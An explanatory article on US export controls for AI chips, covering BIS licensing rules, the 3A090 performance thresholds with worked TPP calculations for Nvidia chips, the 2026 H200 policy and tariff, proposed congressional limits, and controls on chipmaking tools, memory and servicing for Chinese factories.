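# Export controls on AI chips: sector-wide rules and the Entity List

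## How export controls work and how AI chips are made

Export controls on AI chips are government rules that limit who may buy the processors used to train and run artificial intelligence systems, and the memory, machinery and software used to make them. The United States has the most extensive controls and aims most of them at China. Some of its rules cover a class of goods or an activity across a whole industry, whoever the customer is, while others restrict what anyone may send to a named firm or laboratory. Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the world's chipmaking machinery, have their own controls, and the United States has negotiated with both countries to bring those controls closer to its own.

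### Licences and the reach of US rules

The International Trade Administration's *Export Controls* defines an export licence for American businesses as a government document that authorises one specific transaction. Most American exports don't need a licence, and the exporter is responsible for finding out whether a given sale does. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, licenses exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. BIS writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under powers that Congress granted in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Other departments also review licence applications and sometimes take part in writing rules. When BIS released its latest AI chip rule in November 2026, its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026),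 credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

BIS has authority only over items that are "subject to the EAR". BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines the term to include everything physically in the United States, even goods in transit to another country, and every item of US origin, wherever it is in the world. The term also covers foreign-made goods that contain more than a minimum share of controlled US content. That share is usually 25 per cent of the value, but it is 10 per cent for a few destinations such as Iran and North Korea, and zero for certain chipmaking tools bound for China. Some foreign-made goods with no American parts are also covered because they were produced with American technology, software or equipment. Published information and the results of fundamental research are not covered.

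Under BIS's *General Prohibitions*, a transaction subject to the EAR may go ahead unless a rule expressly requires permission. For example, a box of pencils in an Ohio warehouse is subject to the EAR, but its owner can post it to most of the world without a licence.

If a rule requires a licence, the exporter first looks for a licence exception, a standing permission for sales that meet set conditions. If no exception fits, the exporter applies for a licence, and its chances depend heavily on the review policy BIS applies to that kind of sale. Under a presumption of approval, BIS grants the licence unless there is a reason not to. Under case-by-case review, it weighs each application on its facts. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses unless the applicant gives strong reasons to grant the licence.

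A presumption of denial discourages companies from applying for licenses, so it stops many sales that never appear in the refusal statistics. In January 2026 BIS moved Nvidia's H200 chip and comparable or weaker products from presumption of denial to case-by-case review for exports from the United States to China. The change came with conditions, including that shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers. In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS forecast about 100 more applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default.

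### One crate, three triggers

BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* tells exporters to establish what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does. For AI chips, licence requirements depend mostly on three things: the item combined with its destination, the use, and the user. A hypothetical shipment shows how these differ.

A firm in Ohio wants to ship disposable gloves to a company in Chengdu that grinds spectacle lenses. The gloves are subject to the EAR because they are exported from the United States. They are not on the Commerce Control List, BIS's list of the goods it controls, and no other rule requires a licence, so the firm can ship them without one.

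If the crate instead held a server full of top-end Nvidia processors, the shipment would need a licence. The Commerce Control List has one entry for advanced AI chips, defined by performance thresholds, and another for computers that contain them. Both need a licence for China, among other destinations. The item and the country are enough to trigger the requirement, so it applies even if the lens grinder wants the server only to spot scratches in its lenses. A German-owned lens grinder in Munich could have the same server without a licence. The list of destinations that require one can change. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) puts it at about 40 countries before November 2026, when BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS added those five because of the risk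 that chips sent there would be diverted.

The Ohio firm might instead sell the gloves to a Chengdu factory, for its production-line workers to wear while making advanced-node chips, meaning chips made with a process finer than a threshold set in the EAR. The section of the EAR headed *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* requires a licence for any item subject to the EAR if the exporter knows it will be used in production at such a factory, so the gloves need one. Knowing includes being aware of a high probability that the item will be used this way. If the firm does not know how fine the factory's process is, a narrower rule requires a licence for listed chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology, but not for gloves.

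In the last version, the gloves are for canteen staff at a company that makes no chips but is on the Entity List, the BIS register of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. These restrictions can cover every item subject to the EAR, as BIS's *Guidance on end-user and end-use controls and U.S. person controls* explains, and for many listed companies they do. The gloves need a licence again, and they may need one even if the listed company is only a middleman in the sale.

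Some triggers are harder for an exporter to check than others. A laboratory can measure a chip's performance, but an exporter trying to learn whether a foreign factory runs an advanced process, or whether a foreign buyer is a front for someone else, may be dealing with a company that has good reason to hide it.

### From a design file to a data centre

An AI chip crosses several borders before it does any work, and at most stages a handful of companies hold most of the market.

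An AI chip begins as a design. Nvidia, in California, is the largest seller of AI processors, well ahead of AMD, which is also based there. Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres. In China the leading designer is Huawei, with its Ascend line. Most of these companies own no chip factories. Their engineers produce a file describing the position of billions of transistors and the wiring between them. This is too complex to lay out by hand, so designers depend on electronic design automation (EDA) software to place the components, check the timing and simulate the chip before paying to manufacture it. The dominant suppliers are Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, the American-based arm of a German group.

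The file then goes to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. The foundry builds the chip in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. For each layer, it lays down a thin film, projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and etches away the film the pattern leaves exposed. Making a leading chip takes many hundreds of such steps and several months. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the great majority of the world's advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's and AMD's, mostly in Taiwan. Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States are the main alternatives. The largest foundry in mainland China is Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC).

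Foundries buy their machines from an even smaller group. Printing the finest patterns requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands sells. ASML relies on mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both German, and on light sources from its subsidiary in San Diego. Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan lead in equipment for depositing and etching the layers, and KLA, also American, leads in inspection. These machines need frequent replacement parts and regular servicing, so suppliers keep some hold over a factory long after delivery.

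A processor is of little use without memory that can supply data quickly enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked, vertically wired memory chips that sit right beside the processor. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most HBM, and the American company Micron makes most of the rest. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) reports that Changxin Memory Technologies leads the Chinese effort to produce HBM, and that some experts regard HBM as a key chokepoint for Chinese AI chips, including Huawei's.

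Packaging joins the processor and its memory. The packager mounts them side by side on a densely wired base, then seals and tests the assembly. TSMC also leads in packaging, and specialist firms such as ASE in Taiwan and Amkor in the United States handle much of the rest. The Congressional Research Service notes that packaging may now give companies a way around the controls, since a packager can group several chips made with an older process to make up for the lack of one made with a newer process.

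Taiwanese manufacturers, including Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, then build most of the packaged chips into servers. A server commonly holds eight processors, connected by fast links so that they can work on one problem together. American brands such as Dell and Supermicro sell many of these servers, and most end up in data centres. The biggest data-centre operators are American (Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta), and the main Chinese ones are Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. A customer in Shanghai can use chips without importing them by renting time on a server in Malaysia. The rule of November 2026 added a licence requirement for chips going to data centres that provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

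The United States is strongest in chip design, software and several kinds of chipmaking machine, but weak in manufacturing the chips. A typical Nvidia processor is made in Taiwan with Korean memory. American officials can control its sale from Taiwan to China largely because they claim jurisdiction over American technology abroad as well as American goods.

### The turn of October 2022

Until 2022 the United States aimed its chip export controls mainly at named companies. BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 and SMIC in 2020, and in 2020 it also extended its jurisdiction to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American technology, software or equipment. On 7 October 2022 it began to control whole classes of goods and uses for all of China. Advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, now needed a licence for any buyer there, with a presumption of denial in most cases.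 A wide range of goods for Chinese supercomputers and advanced chip factories also needed a licence. American citizens and companies needed one to support such factories even if they supplied nothing of American origin. *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China*, by the law firm Steptoe, reports that senior officials hailed the change as a paradigm shift. The same rule also tightened the restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List.

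The central reason BIS gave in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) was the difficulty of knowing how work would be used. Its earlier controls on what Americans could do abroad generally applied only if the person knew that the work would help a forbidden project, such as a missile programme. China's policy of military-civil fusion, which aims to remove the barriers between civilian research, commerce and the armed forces, made that harder to know, so BIS dropped the requirement that the person know the precise end use. This is a reasonable response, but it is not evidence about any particular buyer, and the rule will stop some sales that would have done no harm.

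The 2022 rule is aimed at military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and surveillance. BIS wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, to run autonomous systems for radar, jamming and signals intelligence, and to improve the calculations used to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also said that Chinese authorities were using AI tools to monitor and track citizens without regard for their rights.

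Officials have also spoken of a broader aim, which is to stay ahead of China. The Congressional Research Service describes US policy since 2018 as an effort to sustain American leadership in chips and AI while slowing China's development of competitive capabilities. The choice of aim affects how to view a sale to a civilian company like the lens grinder in Chengdu. If the aim is to keep computing power from the Chinese military, refusing that company a server is a side effect of broad rules. Civilian purchases matter in themselves if the aim is to keep a lead in AI, because any large addition to China's computing power works against that lead.

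The goal of American technological leadership can support either loosening or tightening a rule. When BIS eased its policy on the H200 in January 2026, it cited the need to maintain American technological superiority. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who heads BIS, said controlled sales to China would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. President Trump spoke of jobs and manufacturing. Ten months later, in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed tighter rules on remote access because they would help protect the American lead in AI.

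## Defining an AI chip by its performance

BIS added entry 3A090 to the Commerce Control List in October 2022. The entry covers any chip that can do enough of the kind of arithmetic AI systems need. BIS could not easily define an AI chip by its purpose, because a processor that can train a language model can also forecast the weather or render a film. The version of the entry in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) includes graphics processors, neural processors and reprogrammable chips among its examples, so a manufacturer cannot remove a product from the entry by renaming it.

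### Total processing performance and performance density

Neural networks, the technology behind current AI systems, spend most of their computing time on an operation called the multiply-accumulate. The chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C). Total processing performance (TPP) measures how much of this work a chip could do at its theoretical peak:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

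MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations a chip can do per second. The formula doubles it because chipmakers' datasheets usually count the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Most AI chips can do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so multiplying by the bit length gives roughly the same score for both. In BIS's example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts.

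BIS uses the highest speed the manufacturer claims in its published material, so an exporter can calculate the TPP from a brochure. Customers get a lower speed, because actual speed also depends on how fast the chip can fetch data from memory and exchange it with other chips. TPP doesn't include either factor.

The other measure, performance density, is the TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's die (the piece of silicon). Only silicon made with modern three-dimensional transistors counts towards the area. BIS combines the two measures into four tests, and 3A090 covers a chip that meets any one of them.

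| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Paragraph a covers the strongest chips. Paragraph b covers a weaker band, and exporters can ship data-centre chips in that band under a licence exception, though they must notify BIS before shipping to China. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes several changes BIS made in November 2026 to the countries and foundries affected, but none to these thresholds.

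Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, shows how the arithmetic works. Its datasheet gives 989.5 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. That figure already counts multiplications and additions separately, so the doubling is included:

TPP = 989.5 × 16 = 15,832

Performance density = 15,832 ÷ 814 mm² ≈ 19.4

Both results are more than three times the limits in paragraph a. Nvidia designed the H20, by contrast, for the Chinese market. It runs at 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, on a die of the same size:

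TPP = 148 × 16 = 2,368

Performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 mm² ≈ 2.9

The H20's total processing performance is 32 points below the 2,400 needed for b.1. It exceeds the 1,600 minimum in b.2, but the chip's performance density is below the required 3.2. The chip therefore falls outside 3A090 altogether.

The H20 has a low density because it is an H100 die with much of its processing capacity switched off, and the idle part still counts towards the area. If Nvidia had put the same 2,368 TPP on a die of 400 mm², the density would have been exactly 5.92 and the chip would have fallen under paragraph a. A designer can get under the density limits by leaving part of the die unused, although that makes each unit of computing power more expensive to produce.

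### How Nvidia redesigned its chips around the 2022 rule

The October 2022 version of 3A090 had no density test. It covered chips that had a score of 4,800 or more, calculated much as TPP is now, and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. Developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly pass partial results to each other, and chips with slow links spend much of their time waiting. Link speed was therefore a plausible way to separate chips for training large models from chips for other work.

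Nvidia's main data-centre chip of the time, the A100, had a TPP of 4,992 and linked to other chips at 600 GB/s. Nvidia produced the A800 for China, with the same TPP but links of 400 GB/s. It then made the H800 for China by cutting the H100's links from 900 to 400 GB/s. The H800 kept the H100's TPP of 15,832, more than three times the threshold, but Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence.

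Slower links were a modest handicap because engineers can arrange the work so that the chips exchange less data. In December 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3, one of the strongest open models of the time, on 2,048 H800s.

In October 2023 BIS replaced the interconnect test with performance density (Mondaq, *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, 2023). A TPP of 4,800 was now enough to bring a chip under the entry, so the A800 and H800 both needed a licence. In the preamble to the new rule, BIS (2023) defended bringing the 2022 controls into force quickly, arguing that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key equipment and stockpile parts. Under the interconnect test, those buyers had most of a year to buy A800s and several months to buy H800s.

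The density test addresses another way around the rule, splitting a chip into smaller ones. With a TPP threshold alone, a designer could divide an H100 into four chips, each with a TPP of 3,958 and a die of about 204 mm². All four could be sold in one server because each would be below 4,800. Dividing a chip does not change its density, so each quarter would still score 19.4 and be covered by a.2.

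No density test applies below a TPP of 1,600, so ten chips of 1,583 TPP each would match an H100's total TPP and fall outside the entry. But dividing the work among more chips takes more time and electricity to move data between them, and BIS evidently judged that chips this small were not worth controlling.

Buyers can also combine larger chips that fall just under the thresholds. About seven H20s have the same TPP as one H100. This costs more in silicon, networking and power, but 3A090 does not limit how many chips anyone may buy. However, the November 2026 licence requirement for foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies is based on total computing power, and applies above 12 million TPP.

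### The RTX 4090 and the exception for gaming cards

The October 2023 rule also covered the RTX 4090, a graphics card for playing video games on home computers, which Nvidia launched in 2022 at a list price of $1,599. Its TPP is about 5,285, higher than that of the A100, Nvidia's best data-centre chip two years earlier. The 4,800 threshold has not changed since 2022, and a fixed threshold will cover more consumer products as they improve. The National Law Review (2026) puts the TPP of Nvidia's B300, a recent data-centre chip, at 54,000.

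A note to entry 3A090 excludes chips that their makers neither design nor market for data centres, provided their total processing performance (TPP) is below 4,800. Consumer chips above that level remain in the entry but qualify for licence exceptions. Notified Advanced Computing lets an exporter ship to China after notifying the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which can then require a licence application. Advanced Computing Authorized covers shipments that need no notice. When BIS revised the two exceptions in April 2024, it noted that neither is available for embargoed or sanctioned countries such as Russia and Iran.

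Nvidia also made a slower card for China, the RTX 4090 D, which it introduced at the end of 2023 with a TPP of about 4,700. Its density is about 7.7, so it would fall under a.2 if Nvidia sold it for data centres. Nvidia sells it to gamers, so it needs no licence under 3A090. Two chips with identical performance can therefore have different legal status depending on how their makers market them.

This makes the exclusion easy to abuse, because a buyer can use a gaming card for anything. Workshops in China have taken the processors off RTX 4090s and remounted them on boards that fit into servers. The card has only 24 gigabytes of memory and no fast link to other cards, so it is poorly suited to training large models, but it can run smaller ones well.

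The RTX 4090 is a fairly mild case of over-capture, meaning the restriction of goods or people that don't pose the risk the control targets. A Chinese gamer who bought the D version got a card with about a tenth less peak AI performance. The thresholds can do more harm when companies misunderstand them. One commenter told BIS that the 2022 rule was so complex that smaller firms would refuse legitimate sales to be safe. BIS disagreed that only a few experts could follow the rule, but it simplified the calculations in 3A090.

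### The H20 and the work of running models

The H20 exposed a larger gap in the definition. Nvidia had cut its arithmetic speed to about 15 per cent of the H100's, but gave it more memory (96 gigabytes against 80) and higher memory bandwidth (about 4,000 GB/s against 3,350). The extra memory and bandwidth suit it to inference, which means running a model after training.

A language model writes its answer one token, or fragment of a word, at a time. For each token, the chip must read essentially all of the model's parameters from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 70 gigabytes. The H100 can read that much about 48 times a second and the H20 about 57 times, so those are the most tokens per second each chip can produce for a single user. Each token requires comparatively little arithmetic, and the H20 has enough capacity for it.

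The H20's advantage shrinks in a busy data centre. Operators serve many users at once, so one pass through memory produces a token for each of them, and arithmetic takes up more of the time. The H100 is also much faster at reading a long prompt. Still, TPP understates how useful a chip like the H20 is for inference. This error matters more as developers use more inference in training, by having models generate many attempts at a problem and learn from the successful ones.

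In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to send China the H20 or any other chip matching the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth. Nvidia warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion. The government imposed the requirement by direct notice to the company and did not add a limit on processors' memory bandwidth to 3A090. A separate paragraph of 3A090 covers high-bandwidth memory, but not memory already packaged with a processor, as it is in the H20.

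By August 2025 the government had changed course and was prepared to license the H20, and Nvidia had agreed to give it 15 per cent of the revenue from those sales.

### The H200 and the January 2026 rule

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 in China, and AMD its comparable MI325X, with 25 per cent going to the US government. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes the BIS rule that followed in January as implementing that announcement. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, 15,832, but faster and larger memory. Nine months after blocking a chip with a TPP of 2,368, the government had opened the way to sales of one with almost seven times that TPP.

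The rule kept the thresholds in 3A090, so these chips still need a licence. It introduced case-by-case review only for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. BIS appears to have chosen these limits to fit existing products. The MI325X has a TPP of 20,919 and a bandwidth of about 6,000 GB/s, while chips in Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, are well above both limits. The bandwidth figure includes memory outside the chip's package, so a manufacturer cannot lower it by moving some of the memory elsewhere on the board.

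To qualify for case-by-case review, the applicant has to certify several things:

- American customers will not face delays in their orders, and production for China will not take foundry capacity away from chips for them.
- The total TPP of the product sent to China and Macau will be no more than half the total TPP of the same product shipped to customers in the United States.
- The chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons uses, and the buyer has screening procedures to keep such users from reaching the chips remotely.
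- The buyer has adequate physical security, and the applicant has given BIS a list of intended remote users in China, Russia and six other places.
- An independent laboratory will test every shipment before it leaves the United States.

The 50 per cent cap is based on shipments to American customers from the product's first delivery to the date of the application. A company that has delivered a million units in the United States since launch could send 500,000 to China. The cap also discourages another round of redesign, because a chip made specially for China would have no American sales and therefore a cap of zero. According to the rule's summary, the new policy also covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.

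The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial stake in the sale. It checks the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and link speed against the application, and may test a sample from each batch. BIS can withdraw a laboratory's approval at any time and for any reason. Laboratories can check these specifications well because they have the chips in front of them, but they cannot test whether a data centre in China will keep a military customer off its servers, so BIS depends largely on what the buyer tells the exporter about that.

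The testing requirement also gives the government a way to collect the money. Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States, and BIS still presumes denial for chips that go to China directly from Taiwan, where TSMC makes them. The chips must therefore enter the United States first. The day after BIS issued the rule, Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on imports of certain advanced chips. Covington (2026), another law firm, expects the tariff to apply when chips arrive for testing. Taxing imports avoids the US Constitution's ban on taxing exports. Chips that help to build up the American technology supply chain are exempt from the tariff.

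The tariff covers a narrower range than the licensing rule. The tariff text, in a copy published by GOMSA (2026), includes chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 if their memory bandwidth is above 4,500 GB/s. The H200, at 4,800 GB/s, is in this band. An H100 has the same TPP but too little memory bandwidth, so it could qualify for case-by-case review without falling in this tariff band.

### What Nvidia sold

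The government approved sales of the H200 to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Reuters reporting summarised in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). In the quarter ended 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. It did not say how much of that came from the H200. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* puts these sales at about 2 per cent of the company's revenue.

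On 17 November 2026 Nvidia said that it was no longer shipping these chips to China, and gave no reason. It was under scrutiny in Washington over its compliance with export controls, but China had also been discouraging imports since January, when, as Covington notes, officials reportedly told companies that they would approve H200 purchases only in special cases such as academic research. By November around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter the mainland. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the remaining obstacle for those chips was Chinese policy.

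### The AI Overwatch Act

The January 2026 rule shows how quickly BIS can move from refusing nearly all sales of a chip to considering them. Congress may limit its power to make such changes. The AI Overwatch Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved 42 to 2 in January 2026, would require a licence to export chips above a set performance threshold to countries of concern and ban exports of chips above a higher one. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Brian Mast, compared it to the restrictions on foreign sales of military equipment. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, opposed the bill and endorsed a post arguing that it would handicap the president in dealing with China.

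Maggie Eastland reported in *Business Standard* in early December that negotiators had agreed to attach the measure to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. That version would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and would restrict remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centres.

The ban would change little at first. *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Nvidia asked for permission to sell Blackwell chips to China and did not get it, and Trump has repeatedly said that he opposes such sales. But even if he later changed his mind, that would not be enough to allow them while the ban lasted.

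Congress would have less control over chips in the licence tier. Under the original House bill, the Commerce Department would notify congressional committees at least 30 days before approving certain licences, and Congress could block a licence by passing a joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would usually need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to stop a sale the president supported.

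## Defining the sector: design, fabrication, memory and equipment

The thresholds in 3A090 apply to finished chips. They would achieve little if Chinese companies could make equivalent chips at home or order them from a foreign foundry, so BIS also controls the earlier stages of production. Many of these controls depend on the definition of an "advanced-node" chip, because it determines which Chinese factories foreign companies can supply freely.

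### What makes a factory advanced

The EAR has separate tests for three kinds of chip:

- Logic chips, which do the computing, count as advanced if the factory uses a process of 16/14 nanometres (nm) or finer, or if the chips have non-planar transistors.
- NAND memory, which keeps data when the power is off, counts if it has 128 or more layers.
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, counts if its memory cells are smaller than 0.0026 square micrometres (µm²), if it stores more than 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, or if each die has more than 3,000 through-silicon vias (vertical wires that pass through the silicon).

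A logic chip counts as advanced if it meets either the 16/14 nm test or the test for non-planar transistors. There are two tests because process names no longer match any dimension on the chip. For the 16/14 nm test, BIS refers to a figure in a 2016 industry roadmap, and a factory could argue about where its own process belongs. Transistor shape is harder to dispute because an analyst can see it with an electron microscope. In a non-planar transistor, current runs through a raised fin or a stack of thin sheets instead of along the flat surface of the silicon. Chips from Intel's first process with fins would count as advanced, even though Intel called that process 22 nm.

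BIS rewrote the DRAM test twice in six weeks. The 2022 version covered memory with a half-pitch of 18 nm or less, half-pitch being half the distance between neighbouring lines on the chip. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), manufacturers could improve their memory without meeting that test, by using more compact cells or stacking dies. The test also missed HBM, which is stacked DRAM. In December 2024 BIS therefore switched to cell area and density, taking its limits from the roadmap's model of 18 nm memory. A standard DRAM cell covers six squares, each one half-pitch wide, which gives the first cell limit:

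6 × 18 nm × 18 nm = 1,944 nm² ≈ 0.0019 µm²

In January 2025 BIS acknowledged that the model did not match the 18 nm memory that factories produce, so the limits missed some factories BIS had intended to cover. It raised the cell limit to 0.0026 µm², which corresponds to a half-pitch of about 21 nm in the same layout. It also lowered the density limit from 0.288 to 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre and added the test for vias, which HBM dies have in large numbers. For stacked memory, BIS divides the total capacity by the footprint of the stack. Eight dies with a density of 0.05 each are well below the limit separately, but reach 0.40 when stacked.

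A factory in China that makes any of these chips falls under the end-use rule, which covers even workers' gloves. Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024) reports that when a supplier applies for a licence, BIS presumes denial if the factory's owner is headquartered in China and approval if the owner is headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries.

TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix had a standing exemption that let them bring American tools into their Chinese factories. In August 2025 the US government announced that it would end the exemption from 2026. The Commerce Department said it intended to grant licences that would let the factories keep operating but not expand or upgrade, according to *How the US exerts controls over foreign chipmakers in China* (Liu, 2025). Samsung makes about 30 per cent of its NAND in China, and SK Hynix makes about 35 per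 cent of its DRAM there.

### A factory with old and new production lines

The EAR generally treats each building as a separate facility. Suppose a company in Shanghai makes 28 nm chips for washing machines in one building and 7 nm processors in another. A supplier can send gloves to the washing-machine building without a licence, provided the company is not on the Entity List.

If the company joins the buildings with a bridge so that production can run across both, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls the bridge a red flag, a warning sign that the supplier must resolve before shipping. Both buildings then come under the control unless the supplier can show that the older one does not make advanced chips. BIS tells suppliers to request an advisory opinion from the agency. If the two lines share one building, the requirement also covers the washing-machine line.

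Another red flag is an older factory ordering a tool designed to make advanced chips. In December 2024 BIS created a licence exception for certain listed factories that were not making advanced chips, and one company initially qualified. Its suppliers can send it older equipment if they notify BIS 45 days in advance, report each installation within 30 days and confirm every year that the equipment is not making advanced chips. The dispute over whole-country tool bans is partly about whether such monitoring can work.

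### Tools for all of China and tools for some factories

BIS controls the most capable chipmaking tools for every destination in China, including factories that make only old chips, and controls a wider range of tools only when they are going to certain factories. For foreign-made tools, Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that the narrower group needs a licence for all of China, while almost all the other listed tools need one only for factories that BIS has marked on the Entity List as involved in advanced production. In January 2025 BIS extended the factory-specific control to other Chinese factories that make advanced logic or DRAM, even if it had not yet listed them.

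Lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns, show how BIS separates the two groups. It calculates the smallest feature a machine can print as a quarter of the light's wavelength divided by the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The most advanced machines that use deep ultraviolet light have a wavelength of 193 nm. A "dry" machine has air between the lens and the wafer and an aperture of about 0.93. An "immersion" machine has water there, which allows an aperture of 1.35:

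Dry: 0.25 × 193 ÷ 0.93 ≈ 52 nm

Immersion: 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 36 nm

The limit is 45 nm, so it covers immersion machines and leaves out dry ones. BIS then divides the immersion machines by overlay, which is how accurately a machine aligns one pattern on top of another. Overlay matters because a factory without extreme ultraviolet machines has to print the finest layers in several passes, and small alignment errors ruin the chip. A machine with an overlay of 1.5 nm or better, such as ASML's NXT:2000i, needs a licence for anywhere in China. One between 1.5 and 2.4 nm, such as ASML's older NXT:1980i, needs a licence only for certain factories. Extreme ultraviolet machines also need a licence for anywhere in China, because BIS applies the stricter rule to any machine of this type with a wavelength shorter than 193 nm.

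BIS uses similar pairs of limits for other tools:

| Tool | Licence for all of China | Licence for certain factories |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion lithography | Overlay of 1.5 nm or less | Overlay above 1.5 and up to 2.4 nm |
| Directional dry etching | Gas valves that switch in under 300 milliseconds; wafer holder with 20 or more temperature zones | Under 500 milliseconds; 10 or more zones |
| Deposition of certain silicon-carbon films | Dielectric constant below 4.4, in gaps under 35 nm wide | Below 5.3, in gaps under 70 nm wide |

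The etching and deposition entries contain further conditions, and a tool is controlled only if it meets all of them. Suppliers can therefore keep selling ordinary equipment, but they also have an incentive to build machines just outside the limits, as Nvidia did with its chips.

A factory could also buy a permitted machine and improve it. In January 2025 BIS added controls on items that reduce both the feature size and the overlay of immersion machines, because existing entries did not cover them. Another entry covers any item designed to increase the number of wafers a controlled lithography machine processes per hour by more than 1 per cent. Suppliers must also treat a customer's request to service a machine altered for more advanced work as a red flag.

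### Parts that fit old and new tools

The controls on tools also cover components "specially designed" for them. Under the EAR definition, a part for use in a listed tool is specially designed unless it qualifies for one of several releases. A hypothetical vacuum valve that fits both a controlled etching machine and an older, uncontrolled one could qualify in two ways. One release applies if the valve has the same function, performance and fit as a part in an uncontrolled tool that is already in production. Another applies if the manufacturer developed the valve for both machines and has records from that time to prove it. Either release would probably take the valve out of the equipment entry.

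The valve can still need a licence because of its destination, as the gloves did when they were going to an advanced Chinese factory. If the buyer is a Chinese toolmaker, it depends on whether the valve is anywhere on the Commerce Control List, even for reasons unrelated to chips. Some pressure gauges, for instance, are listed because uranium-enrichment plants use them. Any listed item needs a licence if a company headquartered in China will use it to develop or produce the chipmaking tools that BIS specifies. If the valve is not listed, the supplier can sell it to the toolmaker unless the toolmaker is on the Entity List.

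In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made clear that the toolmaker rule also applies to listed parts built into other products. For example, an American supplier needs a licence to sell a gauge to a German company if it knows the company will build the gauge into a gas-delivery unit for a toolmaker in Beijing. BIS also stopped limiting the rule to "front-end" equipment, which makes circuits on the wafer, not equipment for later steps such as packaging. Suppliers had found the distinction confusing, and a buyer could claim that a part was for packaging tools and then use it for something else.

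### What Americans may service

The October 2022 limits on US persons who support advanced Chinese factories also cover servicing. US persons include American citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, companies organised under American law, and anyone in the United States. They also need a licence to supply or service tools covered by the China-wide controls, whatever the factory makes.

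Steptoe notes that the restrictions on US persons took effect on 12 October 2022, five days after BIS issued them. ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. The rule also restricted American citizens at other foreign suppliers, although their colleagues with other passports could continue the same work.

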